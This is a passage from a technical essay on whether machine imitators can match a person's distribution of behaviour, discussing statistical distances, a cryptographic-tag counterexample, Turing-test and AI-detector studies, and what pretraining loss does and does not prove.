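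Bounds on W1 need a distance between samples, and there is no agreed distance between texts. If we count edits, "the patient is now stable" is one letter away from "the patient is not stable", while a faithful paraphrase may be twenty edits away. In a program, replacing < with <= can introduce a serious bug, and two programs without a line in common can compute the same function. Distances between embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent texts, follow meaning more closely than edit counts do. But they change with the embedding model, and they can be close to zero for texts with different consequences.

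When W1 is measured in edit distance, TV ≤ W1, because different texts are at least one edit apart. But to guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 this way, the imitator's texts must lie within 0.1 edits of the person's on average, which requires at least nine in ten to match exactly. The smoothness results do not apply, since distributions over strings have no density.

### Samples, search and a secret key

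A person who sends 50 messages a day writes about 180,000 in ten years, and changes over that time. Foster and colleagues' guarantee for a million-parameter network requires 12 billion sequences. That is a worst case, and real training needs far fewer, but the theorems give no assurance at the scale of one person's writing. Pooling many people's writing supplies the data but changes the demonstrator, since p becomes a mixture of all of them.

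More samples would not always help. Suppose a person ends every message with a 128-bit *authentication tag*, a short code that a standard function computes from the message and a secret key. The recipient, who has the same key, recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two tags differ. Each message includes the date and time, so none occurs twice. The imitator writes messages with exactly the same distribution as the person's but appends 128 random bits instead of the tag.

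For a fixed key, each message has one valid tag, and the imitator guesses it with probability 2⁻¹²⁸. The TV between the person's distribution p and the imitator's distribution q is therefore 1 − 2⁻¹²⁸. KL(p‖q) is 128·log 2, about 89 nats, and KL(q‖p) is infinite. If the person pastes in a random string by mistake once in a thousand messages, KL(q‖p) drops to about 6.9 nats but TV stays near 1, so the large TV does not depend on outcomes of probability zero. W1 measured in edits is small, because a random tag written as 32 hexadecimal characters differs from the valid one in 30 places on average, which is 1% of a 3,000-character letter.

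Cryptographers believe that no efficient test can tell such tags from random bits without the key. A discriminator trained on samples will therefore score about 50% on fresh messages. But the recipient, who has the key, rejects the imitator's first message.

F is large enough and there are enough samples, so some other condition must have failed. Computing the tag of a short message takes fewer than a million logic gates, so a network of moderate size with the key built into its weights separates the two sources almost perfectly. Since d_F is a maximum over all networks in F, it is nearly 1. The samples are sufficient because one message with its tag rules out all but about one of the wrong keys, and a second message rules that one out. If we count each of the 2¹²⁸ keys as a candidate demonstrator, the likelihood bound of Foster and colleagues gives a squared Hellinger distance below 0.02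 after 10,000 messages.

The search for a useful discriminator fails because any efficient training procedure that found one would amount to an attack on the tag. Trying all keys at a billion billion per second would take about ten trillion years. Likelihood training fails for the same reason, and the model settles on random bits with a loss of 89 nats per tag.

People do not write letters this way, but they do type six-digit login codes that a phone computes from a shared secret. An imitator without the secret guesses a code correctly one time in a million. Programmers also sign software changes with private keys. Unlike a login code, a signature can be checked by anyone with the matching public key, so a discriminator can detect the imitator, but the imitator still has no feasible way to improve. Shared memories are a loose everyday analogue, since a friend can check an answer to the birthday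 question that a stranger can't.

### Judges and detectors

Most evidence about how well models pass for people comes from human judges. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), 284 participants played 1,023 games. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. The median game had eight messages. When GPT-4.5 was prompted to act as a young, introverted person who uses slang, interrogators chose it over the real person 73% of the time. LLaMa-3.1 won 56% of its games with the same prompt. Without the persona, the two models won 36% and 38%, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23%. The study appeared in PNAS in May 2026, and GPT-5 has also passed a version of the test, according to *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how* (Popular AI, 2026).

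GPT-4.5 passed Turing's criterion because interrogators comparing it with a person chose it as the human 73% of the time. It came closer to what they expected of a person than the actual people did. A perfect imitator would be chosen half the time. An integral probability metric (IPM) takes an absolute value, so it counts the 73% as a difference, and reversing every answer would make the interrogators right 73% of the time. If the two conversations are independent, someone who compares one of each kind can be right with probability at most 1 − ½(1 − TV)², where TV is the total variation distance between the two kinds of conversation. An accuracy of 73% therefore implies a TV of at least about 0.26.

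Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Turing Bench*, gave 557 pairs of transcripts from these games to automated judges. GPTZero, a commercial detector, identified the human conversation in 89% of the pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 in 78%, and the original interrogators in 55%. The interrogators' figure averages 69% accuracy on models without a persona and 40% on models with one.

GPTZero also labelled single transcripts, half of them human, and was right 77% of the time. So the TV between the human transcripts and those from this mixture of machines was at least about 0.55, even though participants could barely tell the two apart.

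As the theory predicts, the choice of F decides what a test detects here. A classifier trained on word frequencies reached 47%, no better than guessing, while DistilBERT, a small language model trained on the same task, reached 78%. GPTZero's accuracy fell to 59% on ELIZA, whose statistics are unlike those of modern models, yet Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 recognised ELIZA every time. In speech the ranking is reversed, and humans do better than AI models. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports 73% accuracy for human listeners, compared with an average of 45% for nine AI models and 63% for the best of them.

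Longer conversations should help judges, because revealing more of a conversation can never lower TV. But *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) found no significant effect of length when people had to spot AI-generated group discussions (p = 0.36), and Hager and colleagues saw no steady trend either. This is weak evidence that judges leave much of the added information unused, since long and short conversations may also differ in other ways.

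The closest test for decisions is *A moral Turing test*, in which participants judged whether a person or a language model had written the justification for a moral or practical choice. Their accuracy was above chance but below 75%. Length, typos and first-person pronouns influenced their judgments, and an imitator can easily match all three.

These figures don't measure the best possible imitator. The machines in the transcripts date from 2025 or earlier, followed a generic persona, and weren't trained against the detectors. The detectors are newer and may have learned from the machines' output. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, 2026) reports 72,191 tests on 37 AI agents across six tasks.

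### What a lower loss proves

Next-token loss requires no judges, but it equals KL(p‖q) plus the demonstrator's unknown entropy, so nobody can measure KL to a human source directly. Every model's loss gives an upper bound on that entropy, but samples alone give no useful lower bound. For example, the authentication tag has no entropy given the key, yet every feasible model has a loss of 89 nats on it. A developer who sees that loss cannot tell whether the model lacks a secret or the person is really random.

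We can still bound it from below. For two models on the same text the entropy cancels, and since KL is never negative,

KL(p‖q₁) ≥ loss of q₁ − loss of q₂.

A better model thus proves a minimum gap for the worse one.

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters fine-tuned on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. On participants held out of training, the average loss per choice was 0.44 nats for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for psychologists' specialised models for the individual tasks. The KL divergence from the participants to the original Llama was therefore at least 0.14 nats per choice, or 14 nats over a session of 100 choices. Centaur's own KL divergence could be anything from 0 to 0.44 nats per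 choice, because the entropy of discrete choices cannot be negative.

The same subtraction works for large language models. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) published the losses of OpenAI's base models, before any reinforcement learning, and proposed loss as a common measure for developers. The losses are reported as log-perplexity, which Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) explains is the next-token loss in nats. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the values are about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model. If these values are comparable, subtracting the later model's loss shows that GPT-4 was at least 0.15 nats per token from the source of the text, and GPT-3.5 at least 0.23. Over a file of 1,000 tokens, that is at least 150 nats for GPT-4.

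The later model can be used to build a discriminator that scores each file by its log-probability under the later model minus its log-probability under GPT-4. Files from the source score 150 on average, while files that GPT-4 generates score zero or less on average, because their mean score is −KL(GPT-4‖later model). This gap in averages does not imply that TV is close to 1, since a minority of files could contribute most of it, but it does show that GPT-4 did not match its source in KL.

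A flat loss curve does not show that a model is close to the entropy of the text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of the published models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. At the end of 2025 an observer could reasonably have thought that the models were approaching the entropy, but loss fell by more than 0.1 nats within the next year. OpenAI now expects to reach losses of 0.68 to 0.70, which would prove that the model with a loss of 0.76 is at least 0.06 above the entropy.

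These numbers are limited evidence about people. All 13 models were scored on a fixed set of files from OpenAI's codebase. The demonstrator is therefore a company's code, with shared conventions, repeated boilerplate and possibly some machine-written parts, and a minimum gap measured on it does not carry over to a person's letters. The set is also small, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a suspicion, which its author doubts, that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. If later models had trained on near-copies of the files, their low loss would be weak evidence of how well they predict fresh text.

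The same post points out that the tokenizer changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Losses per token are comparable only if the tokens cover the same amount of text. If OpenAI did not correct for this and the newer tokenizer splits the code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.76 corresponds to 0.72 in the old units, and GPT-4's minimum gap grows to 0.19. If it splits the code into 5% more tokens, the gap shrinks to 0.11.

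Finally, pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. The assistants people use have a different distribution from the pretrained model, and pretraining losses do not bound the distance between that distribution and human text.

### Narrow tasks and cooperative demonstrators

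Some tasks do satisfy the conditions. Suppose a clerk sorts one kind of support ticket into eight queues. A softmax with eight outputs can express every distribution over the queues, so the clerk is inside G. F can contain all 256 sets of queues, so d_F equals TV and no search over F is needed. About 2,200 tickets are enough to estimate the probability of every set to within 0.05 with 99% confidence. This guarantee covers how often the clerk uses each queue. The choice of queue for a particular ticket depends on that ticket's details, and estimating it again means working from one response per situation.

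Likelihood training avoids the discriminator search, but the demonstrator's entropy is still unknown, and errors still grow with length when the demonstrator's distribution is outside G.

Another approach is to change the person's behaviour. In the essay "Mimicry and Meeting Halfway" (2015), Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that while the machine learns to imitate the human, the human should also try to act in ways the machine can match. Here, that means p moves towards G, and our letter writer would leave out the tag. The drawback is that the person must avoid anything the machine cannot do, so a weaker machine restricts the demonstrator more. Christiano's companion essay, "Against Mimicry", covers other problems with copying. One is that reproducing how a person does something can be harder than achieving the same result, so an imperfect copy may fail at tasks that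 the machine could have done in its own way.

People who want imitation for safety can fairly reply that they don't need a small total variation distance, only an imitator that avoids the harmful acts the person would avoid. Replacing a tag with random bits harms no one, even though KL(q‖p) is infinite. If every use of the imitator amounts to an efficient test without the key, indistinguishability may be enough. This reply is sound for the tag but less convincing for hidden context, where the missing information may be exactly what stops a person from sending a file to the wrong client.

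Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator, which queries the demonstrator when its plausible models disagree, is designed for such cases. In the tag example, its behaviour depends heavily on which models it counts as plausible. Suppose it starts with a prior weight of ½ on tags being coin flips and spreads the other ½ evenly over the 2¹²⁸ keys. If it discards models that are a million times less likely than the leading one, it discards every key at the outset. Only the coin-flip model remains, so the imitator writes random bits and never queries the demonstrator. If it instead keeps every model with weight above zero, the keys predict different values for every tag, and it queries at once. Two or three answers then identify the key, but only if the learner can keep track of 2¹²⁸ models.
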